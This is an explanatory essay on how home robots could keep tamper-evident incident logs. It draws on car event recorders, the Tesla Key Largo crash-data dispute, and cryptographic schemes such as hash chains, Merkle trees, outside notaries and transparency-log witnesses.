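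The most useful part of this design is that it records a request and a takeover separately. If the system issues a takeover request at 14:02:10 and the driver takes the wheel at 14:02:16, the log assigns those six seconds to the system. A robot that pauses with a kettle and calls an operator needs the same two entries, but it would need finer timing. The UN rule requires timestamps accurate to a second, and the kettle fell in half a second. The rule also requires the recorder to preserve the order of entries that share a timestamp, which might still be enough to settle whether the operator's command arrived before the robot's hand opened.

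A 2026 crash in Texas illustrates why a log should record more than whether an automated system was on or off. A Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's house in Katy and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver said that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had been on (Stan 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding the system (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Both statements could be true, because a person and a machine can act on the same controls at once. A home robot's log should therefore store the operator's input and the model's output side by side, even when only one of them controls the robot.

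### Finding patterns without a feed

An EDR describes one crash, so, like a home robot's log, it is poor at revealing a rare defect across many machines. To address this for automated driving, NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators in June 2021 to report certain crashes in which an automated or driver-assistance system had been in use within the 30 seconds before impact. The company submits a form describing the vehicle, the circumstances, the injuries, and whether the system was engaged. The regulator receives no data about the millions of journeys that end normally.

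A few such reports can be enough to start an inquiry. NHTSA identified four crashes from these reports and, in October 2024, opened an investigation into how Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, performs in fog, glare and dust. The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

The duty to report a crash depends on the company finding out about it. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data after an impact learns of it within minutes, while one without such a link may have to wait for a complaint or a lawsuit. NHTSA cautions that this makes comparisons between manufacturers unreliable, because the one with the most reports may just have the best information. A reporting duty for home robots would have the same flaw, and it might reward makers that don't try to find out about injuries.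 Households would need an easy way to report an injury directly to the regulator, with the fault codes, part numbers and software version from the local log attached.

### The Tesla data that went missing

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a T-intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. She died, and he was severely injured.

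The car's Autopilot computer had assembled a "snapshot", data from which Tesla can make a video of what the car detected and the path it was planning. This goes far beyond an EDR, whose 15 required elements include nothing about what software detected. The car sent the snapshot to Tesla within moments of the crash, and Tesla's server confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, a standard step according to Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post article, *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*.

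About two months later, David Riso, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator, took two control units from the wreck to a Tesla service centre. One of Tesla's lawyers had arranged the visit. A technician copied some data to Riso's thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Switching on the computer risked starting automatic processes, including software updates, that might overwrite the deleted file.

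The victims' side sued, and in May 2023 began asking Tesla for the crash data and the video. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what followed. Tesla found footage from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs but no snapshot. Its system normally indexes each package under an identifier for the car's computer and another for the trip. Tesla searched under both, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent the package. It kept to this position through two court hearings in 2024.

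The highway patrol still had the control units, and the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. In October they brought in a specialist known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. Tesla proposed powering up the unit to see what it held, but he strongly opposed this and worked from a forensic copy instead. He found the snapshot within minutes, still marked for deletion, alongside confirmation that Tesla had received it.

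Tesla said its failure to find the data was a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. The plaintiffs argued that it was deliberate and asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule in their favour on the whole case, or at least on the question of a defect. She refused in April 2025, finding insufficient evidence that Tesla had meant to hide or destroy anything. She did find negligence, and ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of producing and testing the evidence.

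Nobody has fully explained how the server copy went missing. Thadani and Siddiqui reported that testimony from an Autopilot team manager indicated that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it. According to Law360, David Shoemaker, who manages the team, thought someone had deleted or moved the data by accident but could not say how or why. Judge Bloom, however, wrote that Tesla had possessed the package on its servers all along. Perhaps the index entry was lost while the files remained. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the Washington Post that the company had been "clumsy" and blamed "the most ridiculous perfect storm".

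The jury saw a video that the specialist had made from the data. The car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 miles an hour, it would cover those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee. Tesla used the same video to argue that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The data established what the software had detected, but the two sides still disagreed about who should have acted on it.

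In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million to the estate of Benavides Leon and $23.1 million to Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). In a motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that the plaintiffs had used the missing data to inflame the jury with talk of a cover-up. The complaint has some merit, since Judge Bloom had found no deliberate concealment and had ruled that the handling of the data could not support punitive damages. She still upheld the verdict in February 2026.

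Tesla appealed. On 9 July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending and records a brief that a business coalition filed the same day.

For a home robot, the most important detail is the automatic deletion. Tesla's procedure deleted the car's copy after uploading it, which left the only copy with the company that would become the defendant. Uploading data after an incident is far less intrusive than a central feed, and a second copy protects against a fire or a lost machine, but the robot should keep its own copy locked after any upload. A dated fingerprint of the file, held by an outsider, would also have shown in 2019 that the snapshot existed, although it could not have restored the contents.

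The recovery depended heavily on one man's unusual skill, and he doubts he could repeat it. He told the Washington Post that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he would get nothing from a similar accident today. Protecting a log from intruders can also lock out an injured person's expert, unless the maker is required to supply a tool for reading the log, as carmakers are for EDRs.

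### From the road to the kitchen

EDRs work as well as they do partly because crashes are sudden and public. The impact provides a clear trigger for saving data. The wreck attracts attention, and police come to photograph the road and question witnesses. In the Florida case they also took the computers and kept them for five years, so neither the driver nor Tesla held the evidence.

Police don't investigate most accidents in the home. If a robot drops a kettle and scalds a visitor, people treat the burn and mop the floor, while the robot goes back to clearing the table and records over its video of the accident. A week later the owner may send the robot back to the maker for repair, and the log goes with it. Evidence from car crashes can be lost too. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson recalled insurers selling wrecks for salvage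 until the parts were "strewn all over North America". He advised owners to have the insurer hold the car until they knew what had happened. Philip Koopman, an engineer, added that nobody should touch the computer, and that someone should document who handles its memory card from then on.

A household could follow similar advice if the robot had a removable log and a button that locked it. A neutral party, such as an insurer or a repair shop unconnected to the maker, could copy the log before anyone moved the robot. That would help with the kettle accident, which everyone would notice immediately. It would do little for a bruise that a daughter discovers three days later, because no obvious accident would have prompted anyone to lock the log.

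The injured person may also not own the record. Benavides Leon and Angulo had no agreement with Tesla, just as the visitor at the kitchen table had none with the robot's maker. Under a rule modelled on the Driver Privacy Act, a robot owner who feared being blamed for a careless command could refuse to share the log. The visitor would then have to go to court for it, and the owner would have sole access to the log for weeks in the meantime.

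## How can a log kept in the home reveal that it was altered?

An owner with sole access to a robot's log for weeks has time to edit it, and the maker or an intruder may also have the means and a motive to do so. Software alone cannot prevent this, because anyone who holds the storage can overwrite it. The realistic goal is a tamper-evident log, in which a later reader can detect the change.

### Chaining the entries

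A hash chain links each entry to the one before it. When the robot writes entry i, it also stores a hash computed from that entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entry i)

H is the public hash formula, and the first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous hash. Suppose entry 4,812 records that a resident's phone sent the command to open the robot's hand, and the resident changes the source to "operator session". The stored hash no longer matches the entry. If he corrects that hash, the mismatch moves to entry 4,813, and each further correction moves it to the next entry until the end of the log.

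But the forger can recompute all the later hashes, since the formula needs no secret. At 1,000 entries a day, the event log would hold 365,000 entries after a year. Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal (2026), in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*, measured software that processed about 134,000 records a second on a workstation. At that rate, the forger could rebuild the whole chain in under three seconds, leaving the false entry in a valid chain. A plain chain therefore exposes damage and careless edits, but a competent forgery can be detected only if somebody else has kept one of the original later hashes.

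### A new key for every entry

In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, added a secret that the logging machine destroys as it goes along. Their scheme uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that software computes from some data and a secret key. Only someone with the same key can produce a valid tag or check one. Leaving encryption aside for the moment, a robot with the current key Aᵢ would add the data Dᵢ to its log in three steps:

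1. It extends the hash chain: Yᵢ = H(Yᵢ₋₁, Dᵢ).
2. It computes a tag for the new end of the chain: Zᵢ = MAC(Aᵢ, Yᵢ).
3. It replaces the key with the key's own hash, Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ), and erases Aᵢ.

A trusted party elsewhere keeps a copy of the first key, which it can use to compute each later key in turn and check every tag.

Suppose an intruder takes over the robot just after entry 5,000 and wants to change entry 4,990. The robot's memory holds only the key A₅₀₀₁. The intruder can compute all later keys from it, but would need A₄₉₉₀ to forge the old tag, and nobody can reverse the hash to recover that key. This property, that someone who takes over a device cannot change its earlier entries without detection, is called forward integrity. According to Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee were the first to define it.

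In the full scheme, the robot also encrypts each entry with a key that it derives from Aᵢ and the entry's type. The trusted party could then give an investigator the keys to the fault codes but not to the voice commands. Aᵢ can't be worked out from these keys, so someone who can read an entry still can't forge one.

Once an attacker controls the machine, it will write whatever the attacker wants, so Schneier and Kelsey's scheme protects only the entries made before then. It can reveal that entries were deleted, but preventing deletion would take write-once hardware, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout. Schneier and Kelsey note that the scheme is unnecessary if the machine has a fast, reliable and permanent connection to a trusted computer, because it can send each entry away immediately, which is the technical case for a central feed. For machines without such a connection, the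 designer chooses how often the machine must report to the trusted computer, based on how often it is likely to be compromised. A robot that somebody might break into once in several years needs far less contact than a continuous feed.

An investigator has to check the tag on every entry. Schneier and Kelsey reasoned that a valid tag on the last entry is enough to verify the entire chain, since each hash depends on all the earlier ones. Ma and Tsudik found an attack that defeats this check. An intruder who holds the current key can alter an old entry, rebuild the chain from there and put a valid tag on the newest entry. The tags on the old entries will then be wrong, but an investigator who checks only the last tag will not notice.

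The maker of a home robot should not hold the log's first key. Whoever has that key can compute all the others and forge the whole log, and the maker may be a party to the dispute. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography so that a person can check the log without holding a secret that would also let them forge it.

Forward integrity assumes that the robot's software worked correctly up to a certain moment and erased its old keys. This is reasonable if the suspect is a hacker who broke in later, or a resident who paid someone to open up the robot after the accident. It is much less reasonable if the suspect is the company that wrote the logging software, because the company could have kept a copy of every key. Protected hardware can make the keys harder to copy.

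### Proving one record with a Merkle tree

Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* describes a model in which nobody trusts the logger, even at the start. The logger must regularly hand out a short summary of the log, which is the root of a Merkle tree. Outsiders can later demand proof that the log still agrees with that summary.

In a log with eight records, the robot hashes each record to get H1 to H8. It then hashes these in pairs to get H12, H34, H56 and H78, pairs those to get H1234 and H5678, and hashes the last two together to get the root. If someone alters record 3, only H3, H34, H1234 and the root change. An outsider who kept the old root can compare it with the new one and tell that something is wrong.

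The tree also makes it possible to prove that a single record belongs to the log. For record 3, the proof consists of the three sibling hashes H4, H12 and H5678. An investigator who has the record, the proof and the original root does the following:

1. Hash record 3 to get H3.
2. Hash H3 together with H4 to get H34.
3. Hash H12 together with H34 to get H1234.
4. Hash H1234 together with H5678, and compare the result with the root.

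Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a million records needs a proof of about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. With a hash chain, the investigator would have to check every entry between the record and a trusted hash. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach give the size of the evidence as 800 MB with a hash chain and 3 KB with their prototype.

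The small proof is useful to a household mainly because the owner could hand over the record of the half-second in which the kettle fell, and prove that it came from the log, without showing anyone the rest of the day. But the proof for record 3 includes the hash of record 4. If record 4 is a short command such as "stop", someone could identify it by hashing likely commands and comparing the results. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

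Crosby and Wallach's logger can also prove that the log has only grown. Suppose an outsider received one root after record 4 and another after record 8. The first root is H1234. If the robot supplies H5678, the outsider can hash the two together and compare the result with the second root. A match means that records 1 to 4 are unchanged, and the outsider can check this without reading them.

These methods reveal tampering only if someone checks the log. Crosby and Wallach observe that a logger that can reliably predict that nobody will check a new entry can tamper with it safely. Few people would remember to audit a household appliance, so the check would have to run automatically, perhaps in an app on a resident's phone. A dishonest logger could also keep two logs, one for the resident and one for the insurer, each consistent with the roots that its reader has received. The resident and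 the insurer would discover this only by comparing roots or by relying on an outsider who publishes a single root for everyone.

The robot should also delete most video after ten minutes, and an investigator must be able to tell this routine deletion from a cover-up. With a Merkle tree, the robot can erase a record but keep its hash, which leaves the root unchanged. Crosby and Wallach also attach attributes to events, so that a logger can prove it deleted only the kinds of events that everyone had agreed could be deleted. These attributes would show an investigator whether a missing record was video due for deletion after ten minutes or a command that should have been kept for a year.

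Small devices can probably run all this. Yağız and colleagues built a Merkle pipeline for household and industrial gadgets that used less than 5 MB of memory. With 10,000 records, checking one took about 22 milliseconds. The average proof took up 1,006 bytes, more than twice the size of the bare hashes, because the software stored them as text. When they corrupted between 1% and 50% of the log, the pipeline found every altered record, as expected mathematically if the root is safe. However, they ran it on a workstation with 32 GB of memory, using synthetic logs, and have not yet tried it on a small device. Even so, a processor a hundred times slower than the workstation could keep up with the robot imagined earlier, which takes 100 sets of motor readings a second.

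A root covers only the records that existed when the robot computed it. If the robot sends out a root every hour on the hour and drops the kettle at 3:50, no root covers the accident until 4:00. Evolving keys protect the entries written between roots, which is a good reason to use both methods in a home log.

### Deleting the newest entries

Someone who wants to hide wrongdoing has the most reason to tamper with the end of the log. A chain with its last 200 entries missing is still valid, because every remaining link is intact. Ma and Tsudik called deleting entries from the end a truncation attack and showed that the schemes of Schneier and Kelsey and of Bellare and Yee are both open to it.

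In the kettle case, the resident could switch off the robot a minute after the accident, take out the storage and delete the last two minutes. The remaining log would look as if the robot had lost power shortly before the kettle fell. The evolving key makes this deception harder to keep up, because if the robot resumes work, its key will be 200 steps ahead of the shortened log and new entries will not fit onto it. But the resident may be willing to stop using the robot.

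Several remedies are available:

- The robot can write a special closing entry whenever it shuts down, as Schneier and Kelsey propose. A log without one ended abnormally, although a flat battery or a blown fuse would have the same effect.
- It can write an entry every second, even if nothing has happened, so that the log shows exactly when recording stopped. Ma and Tsudik object that a fixed rate wastes resources in systems where events come unevenly. That matters less for a robot, which reads its motors at a steady rate whenever it is active.
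- It can keep one running tag for the entire log, which is Ma and Tsudik's own solution. The robot folds the tag of each new entry into the running tag and erases the separate one. To shorten the log, an attacker would need the running tag as it stood 200 entries earlier, and the robot has overwritten it.
- It can send the latest hash to an outsider. In the system that Koisser and Sadeghi (2023), in *Accountability of Things*, designed for smart devices, an outside notary receives hashes from a continuous chain and can detect changes made between one submission and the next.

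The first three methods cannot detect when someone restores an old copy of the log. If the resident copied the robot's entire storage at noon, including the current key and the running tag, and restored it that evening, the log would be consistent but missing the afternoon's entries. Detecting this requires something the resident cannot roll back, such as a hash held by someone else or a counter inside protected hardware.

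A running tag also has a drawback for investigators. If the final check fails, they know that somebody changed the log, but not whether that person altered the command at 3:50 or a battery reading in March.

### Records lost under load

A logger called Nitro deals with that drawback, and with the delay between an event and its signature. Many loggers put new records in a queue and process them a little later. An attacker who gains full control of the machine during the delay can edit the queue before anything has protected it. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, therefore had Nitro compute the tag inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, as soon as the event occurs. Nitro then combines the new tag with the running one and replaces the key:

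Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ ⊕ MAC(Kᵢ, Dᵢ)

The symbol ⊕ means that two values are combined bit by bit. Nitro also periodically saves an encrypted copy of the running tag. An older logger, KennyLoggings, saved its tags unencrypted, so an attacker could delete recent records and restore the tag that matched the shorter log. If the final check fails, the auditor finds the last saved copy that still matches and can rely on the original records up to that point.

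Zhao and colleagues tested Nitro against other loggers in seven demanding workloads, such as a simulated mail server, on virtual machines with 36 processor cores. They measured how much of the log each one dropped because it could not keep up:

| Logger | Tamper-evident | Share of log data lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | yes | 31–98% |
| eAudit with signing added | yes | 10–52% |
| eAudit | no | 0–5% |
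| Nitro | yes | 0–2.2% |

QuickLog2 did so badly largely because it builds on the standard Linux logger, which discards records when it is overloaded. The two eAudit rows show that adding signatures to a fast logger can ruin its performance. Nitro avoids this partly by keeping a separate key and tag for each processor core, so that the cores don't wait for one another, and partly by making the records tiny. In the mail server test, its records averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 for the standard logger.

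The percentages come from servers recording the requests that programs make to the operating system, so they do not apply to a robot, whose motor readings arrive at a predictable rate. But a robot can lose records in the same way. Its computer is likely to be busiest when something goes wrong, with the model retrying, alarms going off and an operator's video starting up, and a logger that shares the processor may then fall behind. A record dropped before signing leaves no broken link, so the log of the accident could be missing events and still pass every test. Numbering each event before it enters the queue would at least reveal the gaps.

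### Should the robot act if it cannot record?

Hashes and tags cannot reveal an event that never reached the log, whether because of a crash, a full memory card or software that drives the motors without going through the logger. One way to close part of this gap is to require the robot to store each command, such as one to open its hand, before carrying it out.

In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) measured how well this rule works for software agents and how much overhead it adds. He studied a gatekeeper that allows or refuses each action an agent requests, such as paying a refund. It writes its decision to a hash chain in a database, waits until the entry is on the disk, and only then returns it. If it can't write the entry, it returns an error. Shaw sent it 155,946 requests in 70 runs, and in 65 of them he crashed, froze, slowed or cut off part of the system, or filled its storage.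 Every decision the gatekeeper returned was in the chain.

He then changed one setting so that the database confirmed each entry slightly before it reached the disk. Over five runs with a crash, seven decisions vanished after the agent had received them, yet all five chains still passed verification.

The rule can instead leave entries for decisions that the agent received too late or not at all. In the main runs, the gatekeeper recorded 287 decisions that never reached the agent and another 4,548 that arrived after more than two seconds, by which time the agent's software would have stopped waiting. An entry therefore proves that the gatekeeper made a decision, but not that anything happened afterwards. In a robot, someone reading the entry "open hand: allowed" would also need to check the motor's actual position to know whether the hand opened.

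With everything running on a single laptop, writing the log entry took about 45% of the gatekeeper's working time per decision at low load. Each write occupied the chain for around 13 milliseconds. One customer's chain could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second, ranging from 19 to 64 across repetitions, with 99% of answers arriving within half a second.

A 13-millisecond write would be too slow for a robot that sends its motors 100 commands a second, because it has only 10 milliseconds for each. But getting the data onto the disk took only about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds. Most of the rest was spent exchanging messages with the database and preparing the entry. Shaw also added a line to a local file and forced it onto the disk in 0.09 milliseconds. This suggests that a simple local logger could be fast enough, although that line had no chain or tag and a robot's memory card may be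 much slower than a laptop's drive. The robot could also apply the rule only to larger decisions, such as picking up the kettle or giving an operator control, and save the motor readings in batches.

Deciding what to do when the write fails is harder. Shaw's system offers two modes. In fail-closed mode, the agent does not act. In fail-open mode, it acts and leaves a marker in a separate file to show that a record is missing. Shaw recommends fail-closed wherever the gatekeeper is supposed to enforce rules, which is easy to accept for a refund because the customer can wait.

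A robot carrying a pan of hot oil cannot safely stop the moment its log fails. Like a safety stop, a sudden halt could leave the pan hanging above a child, or a frail man halfway out of his chair. Refusing to act is usually safe before a task begins but often unsafe in the middle of one. A sensible rule would have the robot test its log before it picks up the pan and refuse to start if the test fails. If the log fails later, the robot should carry on to the nearest safe state, with the pan on the hob or the man back in his chair, and keep whatever record it can in working memory.

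Even that rule conflicts with Winfield's principle that a recorder must never interfere with the robot, because investigators would have to consider whether a full memory card made the robot put the pan down in a bad place.

Both modes can also be exploited. With fail-open, a person who wants to misuse the robot can disable the log first, and the marker will show a gap but not who caused it. With fail-closed, anyone who can fill the storage can stop the robot from working, which is serious for a resident who depends on it to get to the bathroom. The mode probably has to differ by action. Unlocking the front door, installing an update or admitting a remote operator can wait for a working log, and an intruder would most want to keep these actions out of the log. The robot should help someone up from the floor even if the log isn't working.

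## How can an outside party vouch for a recording it never sees?

Several methods for exposing an altered log work only if a notary outside the home has kept one of the log's hashes, which are short values computed from the robot's records. The notary stores and dates the hashes but never sees the records. If the visitor's burn leads to a lawsuit a year later, the notary can confirm that the log shown to the court is the one that existed on the afternoon of the accident.

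### Hiding and binding

The value the robot sends to the notary is a commitment. It has to be binding, meaning nobody can later find a different record that fits it, and hiding, meaning nobody can work out the record from it.

A hash alone is binding, but it hides a log entry only if nobody can guess the entry. Suppose the robot logs the line "bedroom door opened at 02:10" and sends the notary its hash. An employee of the notary who knows the log's format could list every possible line of this kind. If the house has ten doors, and each can open or close in any minute of the day, there are 10 × 2 × 1,440 = 28,800 lines. A laptop can hash millions of short lines a second, so the employee would find the matching one almost at once.

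To prevent this, the robot mixes in a random number r, 32 bytes long, before it hashes the record:

C = H(r, record)

The robot sends C to the notary and keeps r next to the record. The employee would then have to guess both the record and r, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. To open the commitment, the household hands over the record and r, and anyone can use them to recompute C. Every record needs its own r, because if the robot used the same one all day, opening a single record would reveal it, and the employee could again guess the line about the bedroom door.

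With a Merkle tree, the robot can commit to thousands of records by sending the notary only the root. One 32-byte root a minute comes to about 46 kB a day. Video from four cameras takes up 36 GB in a four-hour day, about 780,000 times as much. The robot could also send a root every second, for 2.8 MB a day. A forger would then have about a second to rewrite an entry before the notary held a root that covered it.

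### A notary for smart devices

The scheme that Koisser and Sadeghi published in 2023 puts a notary to work for smart devices. Applied to a robot whose maker's remote operator is taking over, it would run like this:

1. The robot logs "operator session opened" and sends the notary the entry's hash and the time. It also sends the whole entry to the other party to the interaction, here the operator's computer.
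2. The notary places the hash in a tree for the current hour. The time determines the position, with one place for each of the hour's 3.6 million milliseconds. Most places stay empty and take up no storage.
3. At the end of the hour, the notary publishes the tree's root. It also divides the hour into 4,096 slices of about 0.9 seconds and keeps 16 bits of each slice's hash. It can then discard the rest of the tree.
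4. The operator's computer requests a receipt, which consists of the few hashes that link its entry to the published root.
5. After an accident, an investigator copies the log from the robot, rebuilds the hour's tree and compares the root with the published one. If they differ, the investigator sends the notary the hashes of all the slices, and the notary reports which ones do not match.

The slices take up 8,192 bytes an hour. With the root and a 16-byte secret, the total is 8,240 bytes an hour, or about 70 MB a year, however many entries the robot makes. The secret determines which 16 bits of each hash the notary keeps, so a forger who doesn't know it can't test variants of a false entry until one produces the right bits. Each altered entry has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing the slice check, and even if one passed, the root would still show that something in the hour had changed.

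In the kettle case, the investigator could tell from a mismatch in the slice at 3:50:12 that somebody had changed the log for that moment, but not what the log had originally contained. Someone with a receipt can supply that, because they also have the original entry. But if the maker deleted the entry about its operator, a receipt on the operator's computer would be of little use to the visitor, since the maker controls that computer too, so the resident's phone should also get a receipt.

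The notary can learn more about an entry than its time, contrary to what Koisser and Sadeghi conclude. Their device sends a plain hash with no random number, so the notary can guess a short entry such as "front door unlocked" and check the guess by hashing it. Hashing each entry together with a random number would fix this without any change at the notary's end.

The load on the notary is modest. A 64-core server took in about 719,000 hashes a second, which would be enough for about 7,000 robots if each sent a separate hash for each of 100 motor readings a second, or about 700,000 robots if each sent one root a second.

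Later systems differ mainly in where they keep the root. Yağız and colleagues assume there is a safe place for it, such as a security chip or a remote store that only accepts additions. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording the work of AI agents, adds a signed timestamp from an outside service to its own Merkle log. *Agent Flight Recorder* writes its roots to a public blockchain.

### Who should be the notary?

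Koisser and Sadeghi suggest the manufacturer or a regulator as the outside notary. The manufacturer is convenient because its robots already connect to its servers. However, it may be the defendant, and it can change the robot's software remotely. *Traceable World State* warns that an attacker who can replace both the log and every outside checkpoint can compute a new, entirely consistent chain. A manufacturer acting as the only notary would nearly have that power.

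An insurer is independent of the maker, but if it covers the household's liability, it would save money when the log pointed to a defect. A regulator usually has no money at stake, but it would receive a signal from every home with a robot, and households may not want a government office to know when their robot is busy.

A timestamping service is a more neutral option. Under the published standard RFC 3161, it receives a hash, adds the time, signs both and returns the result. The signature shows that the data existed by that time, but the service will sign any hash it receives. On the evening of the accident, a resident could get timestamps for five versions of the log, each blaming a different person, and later produce the one that suits them best. The investigator therefore needs another way to tell which version came from the robot.

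*Agent Flight Recorder* deals with disputes that involve the company running the system. In one scenario, a company's AI agent delegates a task to another company's agent, the task causes harm, and the companies disagree about whether anyone authorised it. Each company has its own log and signing key, so a signature proves only that the company stands by its version. The recorder groups events into batches, links each batch's root to the previous one and writes the result to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers jointly maintain. If a company later submits a second root for the same batch, the first one counts and the second is evidence of misconduct.

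The paper tested this by creating rival versions of a 10,000-event log that split off at ten different points. Each version was valid on its own. The checking software detected all ten splits with the blockchain and none without it. This result was expected if the software worked, since a different history gives a different root. Of the five arrangements the paper compares, only the blockchain doesn't require the parties to agree beforehand on whom to trust. That would help the visitor at the kitchen table, who never agreed to anything. She would still need to know which blockchain account belonged to the robot, and someone would have to check that the roots arrived on time, since a company could delay sending them.

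Cost depends on the network and on how often the robot writes to it. *Agent Flight Recorder* measured the processing required on a test network and projected the fees at assumed prices. They came to about $6.89 per root on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and about a fifth of a cent on a cheaper network that settles its transactions there in bulk. For a single robot, the annual cost would be:

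| Roots written | Ethereum | Cheaper network |
|---|---|---|
| One a minute | $3.6 million | $1,206 |
| One an hour | $60,300 | $20 |
| One a day | $2,513 | $0.84 |

A service that combined the roots of 10,000 robots into a single tree and wrote one root a minute to the cheaper network would spend about 12 cents per robot per year. Households would depend on the service to include their robots' roots, but each could check that it had done so.

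### How witnesses expose a notary with two histories

A dishonest notary, like a dishonest logger, can show different histories to different people. Suppose the maker is the notary and gives the resident's app a root at 4:00, ten minutes after the accident. A week later, it changes the entry for 3:50, builds a second tree and gives its root to the court. Engineers call this a split-view attack. Systems that face this risk typically aim for what *Fortress* (2026) calls eventual detection, which means that either everybody sees the same data or the honest participants eventually find out that they don't.

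*Fortress* proposes that users compare roots through their existing contacts, such as the people they message, instead of a public noticeboard. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) analysed the idea for the public logs that record which certificates websites use to prove their identity. Sharing roots with an honest monitor was enough to detect a log with two histories, but not to hold a dishonest log accountable for bogus certificates. Comparing roots also takes time and effort, and a resident who trusts the app has no particular reason to ask the court which root it received.

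Witnesses make the comparison automatic. A witness is an independent party that countersigns the roots of a public log, called a transparency log. Before signing a new root, it requires proof that the new tree only adds entries to the last one it signed. In the example, a witness that had signed the resident's root at 4:00 would refuse to sign the court's version, because no such proof could exist. The maker would have to take that version to other witnesses.

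To block that route, readers can require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses on an agreed list, as the specification *tlog cosignature* describes. Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* gives a working example that requires two out of three. Two conflicting roots would then need four signatures from three witnesses, so at least one witness must have signed both. An honest witness would refuse, but one corrupt witness would be enough for the fraud to work. In general, if a rule requires N signatures from M witnesses, any two sets of signers share at least 2N − M members. With ten out of fifteen, they share at least five, so the maker would need to corrupt five witnesses. The log would still work if five others were offline. The protection fails if the resident and the court rely on different lists.

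Witnesses never judge whether a record is true, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* points out. They would countersign a log full of false sensor readings as long as no earlier entry had been changed or removed. The article describes a network of 15 small devices kept by trusted custodians. It acknowledges that a single team at Google is responsible for all of them and calls for more independent operators.

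Witness services are still new. In April 2026, Google offered witnesses for development and trial use but was still preparing one for production. Two months later, the network operator IPng was at the same stage. According to IPng's *Certificate Transparency*, its trial witness accepts up to 100 requests a second and has handled 600 in tests. If 10,000 robots each kept a public log and sent a root every minute, they would generate about 167 requests a second, more than the 100 that witness accepts. A notary should therefore merge many households into one log before asking for signatures.

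Until production witnesses are available, a robot could send every root to two notaries with opposing interests, such as the maker and the household's insurer. That would add only 46 kB a day, and the two would have to collude to falsify the history.

### What the timing gives away

Commitments hide the contents of the log but not when each commitment arrives. In Koisser and Sadeghi's scheme, the notary receives a timestamp for every event, so a frail resident's nightly trips to the bathroom would show up as bursts of entries. The household's internet provider would see the bursts too, even if the robot encrypted the messages. Encrypted traffic can also reveal which actions a robot is performing, and *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic* (2023) presents a method for recognising them from traffic patterns. A remote operator's session, with video going out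 and commands coming in, gives an observer far more of a pattern to analyse than a series of 32-byte roots.

Sending roots of the same size at a constant rate, even when the robot is charging, keeps the times of individual events private to the home. The root also has to change when nothing has happened, since two identical roots in a row would show that the robot was idle. Adding an empty entry with a fresh random number changes the root.

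A robot that sends roots at a constant rate can't send an extra one straight after an impact. Doing so would otherwise be a sensible way to protect the evidence, but the notary would learn from the extra message that something had gone wrong. A better approach is to send roots so often that no extra one is needed. If the robot sent one every second, covering only that second's records, an investigator could locate tampering about as precisely as with Koisser and Sadeghi's slices, but the notary would have to store about 1 GB per robot per year instead of 70 MB.

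A family that switches the robot off for a two-week holiday would still reveal that it was away, because the roots would stop arriving. A small box beside the router could prevent this by continuing to send roots while the robot is off.

### What a robot can prove after days offline

Suppose a storm cuts the internet connection from six on Monday evening until nine on Thursday morning, and a resident's bruise dates from Tuesday. When the robot reconnects, it sends a root for everything it has recorded since Monday. The notary can confirm that these entries existed by Thursday morning. If the robot copied the notary's last signed reply into its log on Monday, any entries that build on that reply must have been written after the notary signed it. Within those 63 hours, the entries' dates depend on the robot's own clock.

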